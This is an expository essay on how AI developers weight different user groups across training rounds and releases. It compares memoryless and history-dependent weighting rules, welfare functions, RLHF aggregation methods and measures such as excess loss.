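# Should groups that a model served badly in the past get priority in its later training?

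## Training one model for several groups over time

Developers of large AI models generally train one model for everybody, including speakers of hundreds of languages, people who like short answers and people who like long ones. A group here means any set of users, languages, annotators or data sources whose results the developer measures separately. Training goes in many rounds, and in each round the developer sets, on purpose or by default, each group's weight, which is the share of influence that its results have on the next update to the model. The question is whether these weights should depend only on how well the model serves each group now, or also on how well it served that group before.

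Priority matters because training that helps one group does not always help the others. Among languages, this conflict is real but fairly mild. For *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) ran 774 training experiments, with models of up to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and more than 400 languages. Adding languages to the training mix tended to raise the loss, a measure of error, on each language, because a network of fixed size has limited capacity. Using a formula fitted to their results, they estimate that a developer who wants to cover four times as many languages without doing worse on any of them needs a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much training text, which together take a little under four times the computing.

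Covering four times as many languages takes only 2.74 times the text, about a third less per language, because languages help one another. But the benefit is uneven. Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese gain from being trained together, while Urdu and Pashto interfered with every other language in the comparison. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) concludes that a forecast has to give the loss for each language, since the average can hide which languages gain and which do worse.

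More computing power eases conflict over a model's capacity, but not over what a good answer is. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), a study of 15,000 people in representative samples from five countries, found that people's preferences vary substantially more than the answers of 21 leading language models. A developer can reduce conflict over what a good answer is by letting users customize the model or by training separate models. The developer still has to make one choice for everyone about whatever all users share, such as the default tone or when the model refuses to answer.

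### The setting in symbols

Let $\theta_t$ stand for the model at step $t$, that is, the full list of its parameters at that point in training. There are $G$ groups, and $L_g(\theta_t)$ is the loss of group $g$, the model's average error on that group's data. The developer gives each group a weight $w_{g,t}$. No weight is negative, and at every step the weights sum to one. The update is then

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \sum_{g=1}^{G} w_{g,t}\, \nabla L_g(\theta_t).$$

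The gradient $\nabla L_g$ is the direction in parameter space in which group $g$'s loss rises fastest, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Subtracting the weighted sum of gradients moves the model in a direction that lowers the weighted sum of losses. Because the weights sum to one, raising one group's weight reduces the total weight left for the others.

A developer can set $w$ without writing it down. The share of Swahili in the training text acts as a weight, and so does the number of annotators hired from one country. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, find such decisions at every stage of development, from data collection through the choice of training objective to fine-tuning, and note that a few people usually make them.

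Memoryless weighting sets the weights from the current model's losses alone:

$$w_t = f\big(L_1(\theta_t), \ldots, L_G(\theta_t)\big).$$

Fixed weights, for example in proportion to population, are the simplest case, with a function $f$ that ignores its inputs. Other memoryless rules shift weight towards whichever group has the highest loss at the moment. History-dependent weighting uses every loss so far:

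$$w_t = f\big(L_g(\theta_s) : g = 1, \ldots, G;\; s = 1, \ldots, t\big).$$

Most rules of this type summarize the past as a service record, a running total or average of how well each group has fared. For example, *APPA* (2026), a method for training a language model on feedback from several groups, keeps a record $h_g$ of each group's past rewards and gives the group an adaptive weight proportional to $\exp((1-h_g)/T)$, with $T = 0.1$. At that setting, a group whose record is 0.1 lower than another's gets about 2.7 times the other's weight. The group's weight falls back as its record improves.

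Memoryless and history-dependent rules will often agree. The current model results from all earlier updates, so a group that got little weight before may well have a high loss now, and a memoryless rule can respond to that. The rules can differ when two histories lead to the same current losses. Suppose groups 1 and 2 both have a loss of 1.0 today. In one history, both have had that loss for ten rounds. In the other, group 2 had a loss of 3.0 for the first nine rounds. A memoryless rule gives the same weights in both histories, whereas a history-dependent rule can give group 2 more weight in the second.

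### Weights that nobody chose

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way of fitting language models to people's preferences. Annotators compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A separate reward model learns from all these choices together to give each answer a single score, and the language model then learns to produce answers that score high. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this procedure treats disagreement as noise around one shared standard, and that under ideal conditions it ranks answers by how often a random annotator would prefer them to a random alternative.

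So a group's weight is roughly its share of the comparisons, whether or not anybody intended that. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that RLHF largely sidesteps the problem of how to combine people's preferences. They list seven earlier works on RLHF's undesirable properties, including that it down-weights minority groups.

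*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, August 2026) uses a small simulation to show the effects of pooling. The researchers programmed 60 artificial raters in three groups of 20. One group preferred concise answers of 20 to 35 words, another detailed answers of 60 to 90 words, and the third technical, formal answers of 40 to 60 words. Raters followed their group's preference 80 to 85% of the time and produced 971 comparisons in total on 20 prompts. The researchers trained one reward model on all the comparisons. They then sorted the comparisons into three clusters automatically, without using group labels, and trained a separate reward model on each cluster.

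| | One pooled reward model | Separate reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 46.9% | 67.9% |
| Best-served group | 56.2% | 73.1% |
| Worst-served group | 40.3% | 63.5% |
| Gap between them | 15.9 points | 9.6 points |

Accuracy here is how often the reward model agrees with raters it did not train on. Overall, the pooled model scored below the 50% expected by chance. All three groups gained from the separation, but the group that the pooled model had served best gained the least, 7.3 points, and ended up with the lowest accuracy.

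The rise in overall accuracy is large enough to take seriously, but the narrowing of the gap is less certain. The test set held a quarter of the raters, or 15 people, and perhaps 240 comparisons. If those divide evenly among the groups, each group's accuracy rests on about 80 comparisons and has a standard error of about five points, nearly as large as the 6.3-point change in the gap. Gopinadh and colleagues blame a majority that dominates two minorities, but that explanation fits the design poorly because all three groups had the same number of raters. A simpler explanation is that one score cannot satisfy both people who want 30 words and people who want 75, however many there are of each.

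The simulation had a single round and trained no language model, and it gave each cluster its own reward model as the remedy. That avoids the weighting problem, but a developer who has to ship one model with one default behavior still has to decide how to weight the groups.

### Three ways to add up benefits

To choose weights well, a developer needs some idea of what counts as a good overall result. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (Endriss, 2010) sets out the standard candidates. We write $u_g$ for the benefit that group $g$ gets from a model.

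- Utilitarian welfare is the sum of the benefits, $\sum_g u_g$.
- Egalitarian welfare is the benefit of the worst-off group, $\min_g u_g$.
- Nash welfare, after the mathematician John Nash, is the product, $\prod_g u_g$.

These can disagree even in a small case. Suppose a developer has three candidate models and two equally sized groups that each rate every candidate from 0 to 10.

| Candidate | Group 1 | Group 2 | Sum | Minimum | Product |
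|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 1 | **11** | 1 | 10 |
| Y | 7 | 3 | 10 | 3 | **21** |
| Z | 4 | 4 | 8 | **4** | 16 |

Utilitarian welfare is highest under X, which serves group 1 very well and group 2 hardly at all. Egalitarian welfare is highest under Z, which gives group 1 three points less than Y does and group 2 one point more. Nash welfare, the product of the groups' scores, is highest under Y. Maximizing that product is the same as maximizing the sum of the scores' logarithms, which *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) identifies with the objective that engineers call proportional fairness. On a logarithmic scale, going from 1 to 2 counts as much as going from 5 to 10, so a small gain to a badly served group can outweigh a larger gain to a well-served one, but not if the larger gain is large enough.

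The option with the highest product also stays the same when a group reports its satisfaction on a different scale. If group 2 uses a scale from 0 to 100, all its ratings are ten times higher. The sums become 20, 37 and 44, so Z now has the highest utilitarian welfare. The minimums become 10, 7 and 4, so X now has the highest egalitarian welfare. The products all grow tenfold, so Y still has the highest Nash welfare. According to *On the Fairness of Normalized p-Means for Allocating Goods and Chores* (2024), Nash welfare is the only function with this property in a large family that includes the other two. However, it requires every group's benefit to be positive, since a single zero makes the whole product zero.

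None of the three functions settles whether the past should count. All three ignore past benefits if $u_g$ is the benefit from the current model, but they depend on history if $u_g$ is the total or average benefit since the beginning, so changing the definition can lead to a different choice of model under the same function.

### Training steps and releases

The subscript $t$ can stand for a training step, which is one update inside a training run, or a release, which is a version that people use. People don't use the model in the middle of a run, so if its Hindi is poor at step 4,000 and good at the end, no Hindi speaker has been worse off. Within a run, the case for group weights based on past performance must therefore depend on how they affect the finished model.

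People use each release of a model, and releases come often. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record updates to the Instant models in ChatGPT on February 10, March 3, March 16 and May 28, 2026. The updates changed things like tone, the number of caveats and the use of bullet points, which some users will have welcomed and others not. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) points out that updates can also change the gaps in error rates between demographic groups. Withdrawing a bad release does not undo the time people spent using it. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering, but only after it had been in ChatGPT for days.

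When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, some paying users complained that they preferred the older model's warmth and needed more time to move their work over. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for a while and wrote that this feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 (OpenAI, 2026). By January 2026, only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. This shows that a dissatisfied minority can influence later training, but not that the developer gave weight to past treatment as such. Those users still lacked what they wanted when OpenAI responded, so a rule that ignored the past could also have helped them.

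*Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) uses a vaccine example to show the difference between judging a process at its end and judging it along the way. Two countries are to share 80,000 doses. Under one plan, country A receives 20,000 doses a month for two months, and then country B does. Under the other, each country receives 10,000 a month for four months. Both countries end up with 40,000 doses, but the first plan leaves B unprotected for two months. The plans look identical if we compare only the final totals. If we saw only one month's shipment, we couldn't tell whether B was catching up or pulling ahead. Successive releases of a model are like the monthly shipments because each one reaches users, while the steps of a training run are more like doses moving around inside a warehouse.

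In some systems, the line between a training step and a release is unclear. The company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on the reactions of people who are using it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle in which the company collects reactions to the current version, updates the model, tests it and releases the new version, as often as every five hours. These updates look like training steps, but people use each version, so they count as releases when we ask who was badly served. Any single version is likely to do little harm, since the next may be only hours away, but the harm can add up for a group that fares badly in version after version.

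### A running example

Suppose a developer ships one update a month to one model. Group A makes up 50% of the model's users, group B 30% and group C 20%. Each month every group has one main complaint, and the update can fix only one of the three. In January, A might want shorter answers, B better Portuguese and C fewer refusals of medical questions. In February each will want something else. If the developer passes over a group in January, that group's complaint goes unfixed until at least February.

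Suppose the developer fixed A's complaint in January, February and March. In April the groups bring new complaints, each equally serious for the group's own members. If the developer considers only the current model, B and C have the same claims they had in January. But they have gone three months without a fix, and voting rules that count past losses would have strengthened their claims each month. The developer has to decide whether those three months matter and, if they do, whether C's wait should count as much as B's when C has two thirds as many people.

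## Weighting groups by present performance alone

A developer who ignores the past still has to choose how much extra weight a badly served group gets today. The most extreme choice is to give it everything. At each step, the developer trains only on the group with the highest current loss:

$$w_{g,t} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } L_g(\theta_t) \text{ is the highest loss} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

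*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) shows the appeal of this rule with a short proof. Suppose one model gives most users a reward of $u$ and a hard-to-please fraction $\varepsilon$ of them a lower reward, $v$. A second model gives the majority $\Delta$ more and the minority $\Delta$ less. The second model's average reward is higher by $(1-2\varepsilon)\Delta$, so someone maximizing the average would choose the second model whenever the minority is less than half of users, however low $v$ already was, while someone maximizing the minimum would choose the first.

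*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu et al., 2024) applies the worst-first rule to language models. It first trains a separate reward model for each group. If the groups are unknown, it assigns each annotator to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices, refits the reward models, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Then, at each training step, it computes each group's average reward under the current language model and updates the model using only the reward of the group with the lowest average, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

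Chakraborty and colleagues tested MaxMin-RLHF on a 7-billion-parameter model, with simulated annotators from three pairs of groups with conflicting tastes. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, a single reward model predicted the majority's choices 72% of the time and the minority's 42%. Language models trained with a single reward model on such lopsided data beat the original model in 45 to 46% of comparisons by the minority's standards, against 56 to 60% for MaxMin-RLHF. But the researchers say they trained their separate reward models on an even mix of users, so the fairer comparison is with a single reward model that also had an even mix. With that reward model, the figure for the same groups was 52 to 54%. Each comparison used 50 test prompts, too few to establish the remaining gain of two to eight points for any one pair, though all three pairs showed a gain.

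The even mix matters because the rule needs good data on the group it favors. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated an experiment from the MaxMin-RLHF paper, in which a majority liked positive movie reviews and a minority liked short ones. They varied the minority's share and found that the minority fared roughly as well as the majority only once its share reached about 20%. With fewer minority annotators, the minority's reward model is inaccurate, and giving it all the weight pushes the language model hard in a partly wrong direction. They propose using everyone's data to learn the tastes that groups share, and each group's own data to learn only how it differs.

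### Softer rules

*APPA* points out that training on one group at a time also discards the information in every other group's reward at each step, and may stall once the worst group improves. *MPO* (2025) adds that balancing competing objectives makes training unstable and that several reward models are expensive to train. Most later rules therefore give the worst-served group more of the weight, but not all of it.

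One way is to replace the average loss with a *tilted* loss, which Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, developed as a general tool for machine learning. For equally sized groups it is

$$\frac{1}{\tau}\log\left(\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} e^{\tau L_g(\theta)}\right).$$

The developer sets the tilt, $\tau$. As $\tau$ approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary average, and as $\tau$ grows it approaches the highest loss. Taking the gradient shows which group weights the formula implies. The exponential brings down a factor of $\tau$, which cancels the $1/\tau$ in front, and the logarithm divides by the sum, leaving

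$$w_g = \frac{e^{\tau L_g(\theta)}}{\sum_{j} e^{\tau L_j(\theta)}}.$$

The weights are a softmax of the groups' current losses. For a class of simple statistical models, Li and colleagues proved that a higher tilt, which gives more weight to the worst-served groups, never raises the highest loss in the finished model but never lowers the average loss either.

A second rule uses a power of the loss instead of an exponential. *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning* (Li, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2019) adapted it from wireless networks for models trained across many devices without collecting their data in one place. It minimizes $\sum_g p_g L_g^{q+1}/(q+1)$, where $p_g$ is usually the group's share of the data. The gradient gives group $g$ a weight proportional to $p_g L_g^q$. At $q=0$ the weights depend only on group size, and at a large $q$ the worst-served group again dominates.

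The power rule can help the worst-served groups with little loss of accuracy elsewhere. On data from a network of vehicle sensors, moving from $q=0$ to $q=5$ raised accuracy on the worst-served tenth of devices from 43% to 70%. The best-served tenth lost less than two points, and average accuracy hardly changed. On artificial data, accuracy on the worst-served tenth rose from 19% to 31%, while the average fell from 80.8% to 79.0%. On a clothing-recognition task, the power rule did slightly better for the worst-off group than a rival method that optimizes for that group alone. Accuracy on the hardest category was 74% under the power rule and 71% under the rival, although the rival's result varied by about four points between runs.

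Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, combine rewards instead of losses. If $r_g$ is group $g$'s reward for a particular response, the combined reward is

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\left(\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} e^{\alpha r_g}\right).$$

This is the tilted loss with rewards in place of losses, so giving priority to the worst-off now requires a negative $\alpha$. The formula gives the minimum reward when $\alpha$ is minus infinity, the average when it is zero and the maximum when it is plus infinity. With a negative $\alpha$, it satisfies the Pigou–Dalton principle, under which shifting reward from a better-off group to a worse-off one never makes the outcome worse, provided their positions aren't reversed. The developer chooses a fixed $\alpha$ before training. The formula is applied to each response separately,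 so a group gets extra influence on the responses it dislikes, whatever its average reward. Park and colleagues tried five values of $\alpha$ on summaries of online posts, using accuracy, coverage and coherence to stand in for three groups' rewards, and printed sample outputs. Their experiment shows that the method runs, but not how it would affect real groups.

Park and colleagues also show that rules that come close to taking the minimum give annotators a reason to exaggerate. Suppose annotators state how strongly they favor each of two answers, and the rule takes the lowest support for each answer and rescales the two figures to sum to 100%. Everyone except Nora gives the first answer 20% and the second 80%. Nora actually prefers the first by 60 to 40, and the combined result is 33 to 67. If Nora reports 87 to 13 instead, the result becomes 60 to 40, which matches Nora's actual preference.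 Park and colleagues propose charging annotators for the effect they have on everybody else. A developer who pays annotators could do this, but it would be hard to impose on ordinary users.

### One set of losses under each rule

Take groups A, B and C from the running example, with 50%, 30% and 20% of users, and suppose their current losses are 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. The rules then give these weights, in rounded percentages:

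| Rule | A (loss 1.0) | B (loss 1.5) | C (loss 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| Worst group only | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Power, $q=1$ | 22 | 33 | 44 |
| Power, $q=5$ | 2 | 19 | 79 |
| Softmax, $\tau=1$ | 19 | 31 | 51 |
| Softmax, $\tau=5$ | 1 | 8 | 92 |
| Power, $q=1$, times group size | 37 | 33 | 30 |
| Softmax, $\tau=5$, times group size | 1 | 11 | 88 |

The fixed-parameter rule of Park and colleagues with $\alpha=-1$ gives the same weights as the softmax with $\tau=1$, if we treat the reward as the negative loss and look at a single response.

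Multiplying by group size can undo a mild preference for the worst-served. With $q=1$, C has twice A's loss but gets less weight, because it has fewer than half as many users. A strong preference outweighs differences in size. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), which uses a similar fixed parameter to decide whose feedback to collect, proves more generally that once the parameter is negative enough, all sets of positive group weights lead to the same allocation, the one that is best for the worst-off.

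The choice between power and exponential weights also matters. Adding 10 to every loss would not change the softmax weights, which depend only on the differences between losses, but it would change the $q=1$ weights to 32, 33 and 35, because they depend on the ratios between losses.

Now suppose training lowers C's loss to 1.4. The worst-first rule moves all its weight to B, and the softmax with $\tau=1$ gives A 24%, B 40% and C 36%. Both rules would assign the same weights whether C's loss had been 2.0 for a single step or for a year.

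### Why training is not like dividing food

Li and colleagues justified borrowing from wireless networks by treating the shared model as a resource that serves its users, much as a radio channel does. The comparison holds for a single round but breaks down over time. Giving one phone a second of airtime doesn't change the channel afterwards, so an engineer who wants to know which phones have been waiting has to keep a list. Food is similar, although hunger gives some indication of who has gone without.

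Training leaves its results in the model. Applying the update rule over and over from the first step gives

$$\theta_T = \theta_1 - \eta \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\sum_{g=1}^{G} w_{g,t}\,\nabla L_g(\theta_t).$$

A model's current parameters are its starting parameters plus every weighted update since, so they reflect past neglect. If the developer neglected Swahili for the first thousand steps and nothing has made up for it, the model is still bad at Swahili. A rule that favors groups with high current losses will give Swahili more weight until the gap closes, without any record of how the gap arose.

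In training, a group's present loss already reflects past neglect, which was not the case in the settings where people first worked out fair rules for repeated decisions. A history-dependent rule can therefore count the same neglect twice, once through today's high loss and again through the service record. Neglected groups also eventually get their turn in training without such a rule, which is much of what people want from one.

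A model's parameters are an unreliable record of what earlier training gave each group. Later training can damage what a model learned before, and the extent of the damage depends on the later material and on how the model first learned the skill. *Mind the Domain Gap* (2026) reports that models that learned a skill through reinforcement learning kept 84% of it after further training on code, a fairly close subject, and 95% after training on summarization, a distant one. Models that learned the skill by imitating examples kept 78% after training on code. A model can therefore become worse at serving one group because the developer later trained it to serve another.

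Groups also interfere with one another unequally. *Interference Matrix* (2025), a study of 83 languages, found that languages with little training text suffer more from sharing a model and are also more likely to harm its performance on other languages. Longpre and colleagues found that pairs of languages with the same script interfered less than pairs with different scripts. A language with its own script may therefore have a high loss even if it was given generous weight in training, so its present loss is evidence that it needs help but only weak evidence that it was neglected in the past.

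Even as a measure of need, the current loss can mislead. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) taught a model two sets of facts about invented people, then trained it on new people whose facts overlapped with only one of the sets. Recall of the other set collapsed, partly recovered even though those facts never appeared again, and then slowly declined. During the collapse, the new training shifted the internal representations of all the old facts in the same direction, which hid the facts without erasing them. Once the model had learned the new facts, further training mostly undid the shift.

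If the hidden facts had belonged to one group of users, a developer who checked at the lowest point of the collapse would have raised that group's weight to fix a problem that was about to shrink on its own. Two groups with the same loss can need very different amounts of training, and their earlier results may help show which needs more. So even a developer who cares only about future performance has a reason to keep some records, as evidence about the model rather than as grounds for compensation.

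### Two groups that are equal today

We have to set that evidence aside to isolate the dispute over compensation. Suppose the current release has a loss of 1.0 on each of two groups of the same size. Extra weight would help both groups equally, and both can expect the same performance from future releases if the developer treats them alike. The only difference is that the previous ten releases served group 1 well and group 2 badly.

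When two groups perform equally well today, every memoryless rule that treats groups symmetrically gives them equal weight, while a history-dependent rule can favor the group that was served badly in the past. *APPA* keeps a record for each group and updates it at each training step, keeping 80% of the old record and adding 20% of the latest reward. Suppose a developer updated the records once per release instead, and used the output of *APPA*'s weight formula directly as group weights. If group 1's reward was always 0.8, while group 2's was 0.5 for a long time and is 0.8 today, their records are 0.80 and 0.56. Group 2 would then get 92% of the weight in the next round and group 1 would get 8%. After ten more releases with a reward of 0.8 for both groups, the split would be about 56 to 44. The full *APPA* method would treat the two groups alike here, because it ignores the records and takes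 a plain average when the groups' current rewards are nearly equal.

The ten earlier models in the example must be releases, because if they were only steps in a training run, nobody in group 2 would have anything to be compensated for.

The example also shows that the disagreement between the two kinds of rule is narrow. Both favor the group when a past shortfall persists. They can differ when the developer has already fixed the shortfall or the group no longer needs the help. For example, a student who wanted help with an exam in May has no use for it in June, and tests of the model in June may show no problem.

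### The case for ignoring the past

The best argument for memoryless weighting is that training can change only the current model and its successors, not the ten bad releases people have already used. If both groups stand to gain equally now, favoring one because of its history usually reduces the total benefit, since extra weight tends to help a group less when it already has more. Suppose a group's improvement is proportional to the square root of its weight. Then a split of 92 to 8 produces about 12% less total improvement than an even split, and group 1 bears the loss although its members did nothing wrong.

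Memoryless rules are also easier to run because they need only one set of test results for the current model. A service record needs results that remain comparable as tests, users and group boundaries change. Even without a record, responding to current losses improves on fixed weights. Li and colleagues found that giving every device equal weight throughout training did well on the training data but produced less even results on new data than their power rule. They suggest that equal weights let the model overfit devices with little data, while the power rule gives a device less weight once its loss is small.

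Finally, a memoryless rule cannot overcompensate for the past. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, imagine that Alice alone receives goods for ten rounds before Bob joins. A rule that equalizes lifetime totals then gives Bob everything until he catches up, although Alice took nothing from him in the earlier rounds. Something similar could happen if a developer added a new language in the eleventh release and counted the other languages' gains from the first ten against them. Kumar and Yeoh's solution is to give older rounds less and less weight, which reduces the problem while keeping some memory of the past. A memoryless rule can still help a group too much in one round, but it will correct this after the next measurement.

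### Small advantages that add up

Kumar and Yeoh also give the standard example against memoryless rules. In every round, Alice and Bob divide a cake and a donut, one item each. Alice values the cake at 0.2 and the donut at 0.5, and Bob values them at 0.3 and 0.5. Giving Alice the donut yields benefits of 0.5 for her and 0.3 for Bob, while giving it to Bob yields 0.2 for Alice and 0.5 for him. The first division has the higher sum, minimum and product, so maximizing utilitarian, egalitarian or Nash welfare in each round means choosing it every time. After ten rounds, Alice has 5.0 and Bob has 3.0. Giving Bob the donut in four of the ten rounds would have left them with 3.8 each and reduced the total benefit by 0.4.

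No single round in this example is unfair by the egalitarian standard. Bob falls behind because the same small difference in tastes decides every round, so examining the present round more closely won't reveal the problem. Giving more weight to the worst-off doesn't help either, since Bob is already the worse-off person the egalitarian rule is meant to protect.

How far this applies to training depends on whether needs persist. In the running example, where new complaints replace the old ones each month, a developer who always makes the fix that helps the most people will choose A every time, so after a year A has had twelve fixes and B and C have had none. If January's complaints had stayed open, the current model would have had two unsolved problems for B and C by February, and a developer following a worst-first rule would have chosen one of those groups.

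A developer can avoid the worst of this without keeping a record by drawing lots. If each group's chance of getting the monthly fix equals its share of users, A would average 6 fixes a year, B 3.6 and C 2.4. But the odds are the same every month, so C's chance would be no higher after eleven months without a fix, and C would get no fixes in about 7% of years.

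## How to measure that a group was underserved

A developer who wants the past to count has to decide what to write down after each round. A running total adds up errors of measurement along with real shortfalls, so a poor choice does more harm the longer the record runs. Developers have five main options:

| Measure | Entry for group $g$ in round $t$ |
|---|---|
| Raw loss | $L_g(\theta_t)$ |
| Excess loss | $L_g(\theta_t) - L_g^{\text{ref}}$, where $L_g^{\text{ref}}$ is the loss of a reference model, or of the best attainable model, on the same group |
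| Improvement | $L_g(\theta_{t-1}) - L_g(\theta_t)$ |
| Share of training | The group's share of the data, or its weight $w_{g,t}$ |
| Satisfaction | The average rating that the group's users give |

A high loss or excess loss is a sign that a group was underserved, and so is a low value on any of the other measures. Only released models have satisfaction ratings.

The measures can give completely different results. For example, we can consider the losses of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 from the earlier comparison of weighting rules alongside each group's loss under the previous release and the lowest loss any model of this size could reach on that group.

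| Group | Previous loss | Current loss | Best attainable | Excess loss | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | **0.0** |
| B | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.6 | **0.9** | 0.3 |
| C | 2.1 | **2.0** | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

C is the most underserved group when measured by raw loss, B when measured by excess loss, and A when measured by improvement. But A has stopped improving because it has little room left to improve, and further training could reduce C's loss by only 0.1. If the aim is to train where training helps most, B should come first. The softmax rule with $\tau=1$ gives C 51% of the weight and B 31% when it uses raw losses, but gives B 51% and C 23% when it uses excess losses.

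### Losses that training cannot lower

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) splits a group's expected error into three parts. Bias is error from using a type of model that fits the group badly, variance is error from having limited data, and noise is the error that remains even for the best possible prediction from the available information. More data can reduce variance and a more flexible model can reduce bias, but neither can reduce noise.

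Preference data is often noisy. In Gopinadh and colleagues' simulation, raters departed from their group's preference on 15 to 20% of comparisons, so even a reward model that matched each group's preference exactly would disagree with them that often. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) shows that equal noise in two groups' input data can also produce a gap in loss between them, even with unlimited data and the same true relationship between inputs and outcomes in both groups.

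A record of raw losses makes this problem worse. Suppose C's loss stays at 2.0 whatever the developer does, while B's is 1.5 and could fall to 0.6. The developer makes each group's weight proportional to $\exp(0.1 \times \text{total loss so far})$. After one round, C's weight is 1.05 times B's. After 50 rounds it is 12 times B's, and after 100 rounds 148 times, even if B has not improved. If B does improve, its total loss grows more slowly, so its weight falls behind C's even faster. A memoryless softmax with $\tau=1$ would also wrongly favor C, but C's weight would stay at 1.6 times B's. A running average would also keep the error from growing, since C's average never exceeds 2.0.

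For some purposes, a group with noisy labels should even get less weight. *Sampling and Loss Weights in Multi-Domain Training* (2025) considers groups that share one true linear relationship and differ only in how noisy their labels are. The most accurate estimate weights each example by the inverse of its group's noise variance, so an example from a group with four times the variance gets a quarter of the weight. This doesn't carry over to groups that want different things, because data from other groups can't replace theirs.

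### Subtracting what was attainable

Excess loss is a model's loss on a group minus the part that no model could avoid. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, call this "regret" and propose choosing the model whose largest regret on any group is smallest. In their example, a model must guess the same number for two groups, and only two guesses are available. Every value in group 1 is 0.1, while the values in group 2 are 0 or 1 with equal chance. The loss is the squared error.

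| Guess | Loss, group 1 | Loss, group 2 | Excess, group 1 | Excess, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 |

Group 2 has the higher raw loss whether the guess is 0.3 or 0.6, so a worst-first rule based on raw loss chooses 0.6. Compared with 0.3, this lowers group 2's loss by 0.03 and raises group 1's by 0.21. Most of group 2's loss, 0.25, comes from the coin flip, and no guess can reduce that part. Excess loss leaves it out, and minimizing the largest excess loss gives a guess of 0.3.

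Language model developers know excess loss mainly from a method for choosing the mix of training text. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, first train a small reference model on the default mix. Then they train a second model of the same size and, at each step, compare the two models' losses on every source of text, such as Wikipedia or GitHub. If $e_{g,t}$ is the excess loss on source $g$, the update is

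$$w_{g,t} \propto w_{g,t-1}\, e^{\eta\, e_{g,t}},$$

plus a small adjustment that keeps every weight above zero. Here $\eta$ sets how fast the weights move. Since each step multiplies the previous weight, the weights depend on the running total of excess losses. Finally, they average the weights over all steps and use the result as the data mix for a much larger model.

Using 280-million-parameter models to set the training mix for an 8-billion-parameter model raised its average accuracy on five tasks by 6.5 points over the default mix of a 22-source dataset. Loss fell on all 22 sources, including those whose share the method had cut. In a test on smaller models, using the raw loss alone did not produce the same gains. The evidence that the method finds especially good mixes is weaker. On a second dataset, its first round did not clearly improve accuracy over an equal mix. The survey *Rethinking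 Data Mixture for Large Language Models* (2025) cites later work in which most such methods did only slightly better than an equal mix, or worse.

Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026) tested fairness between groups more directly in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, by simulating four groups of patients who had taken different medical tests. The largest group's tests were so noisy that its best attainable loss was 1.01, against 1.10 for a model that ignored the tests. The smallest group had accurate tests and a best attainable loss of 0.15. Prioritizing the group with the highest raw loss left the largest group 0.02 above its best and the smallest 0.51 above. With excess loss, the amount by which a group's loss exceeds its best, the worst group's gap was 0.39, though six runs are too few to rule out chance. The gain was clearer when the groups had no tests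 in common, where the gap fell from 0.27 to 0.12. When the smallest group had only 30 patients and shared a test with the others, the choice of measure hardly mattered, because that group had both the highest raw loss and the highest excess loss.

Excess loss doesn't always lead to the better choice. Agarwal and Zhang describe a case in which group 1's loss is 0.5 under one model and very slightly more under another, while group 2's is 0.9 under the first and 0.4 under the second. A third model serves group 1 perfectly, so group 1's excess loss is at least 0.5 under both. Minimizing the largest excess loss then favors the first model, which gives group 1 a negligible gain and group 2 a much higher loss. The problem comes partly from considering only the largest excess loss, since the sum would favor the second model. It also comes from comparing a shared model with the best model for one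 group, which can be a standard that no compromise between the groups could meet.

### A biased reference model

Excess loss is a reliable measure only if the reference model's loss is close to the lowest a model could reach. Suppose a model could reach a loss of 1.0 on Swahili, but the reference model saw little Swahili text and has a loss of 1.9. A new model with a loss of 2.0 then has a measured excess of 0.1, when its true excess is 1.0. If English has a true excess of 0.2 and an accurate reference, English looks twice as underserved as Swahili. A reference model trained on the default data mix, as in DoReMi, is prone to this error because the effects of earlier neglect become part of the baseline.

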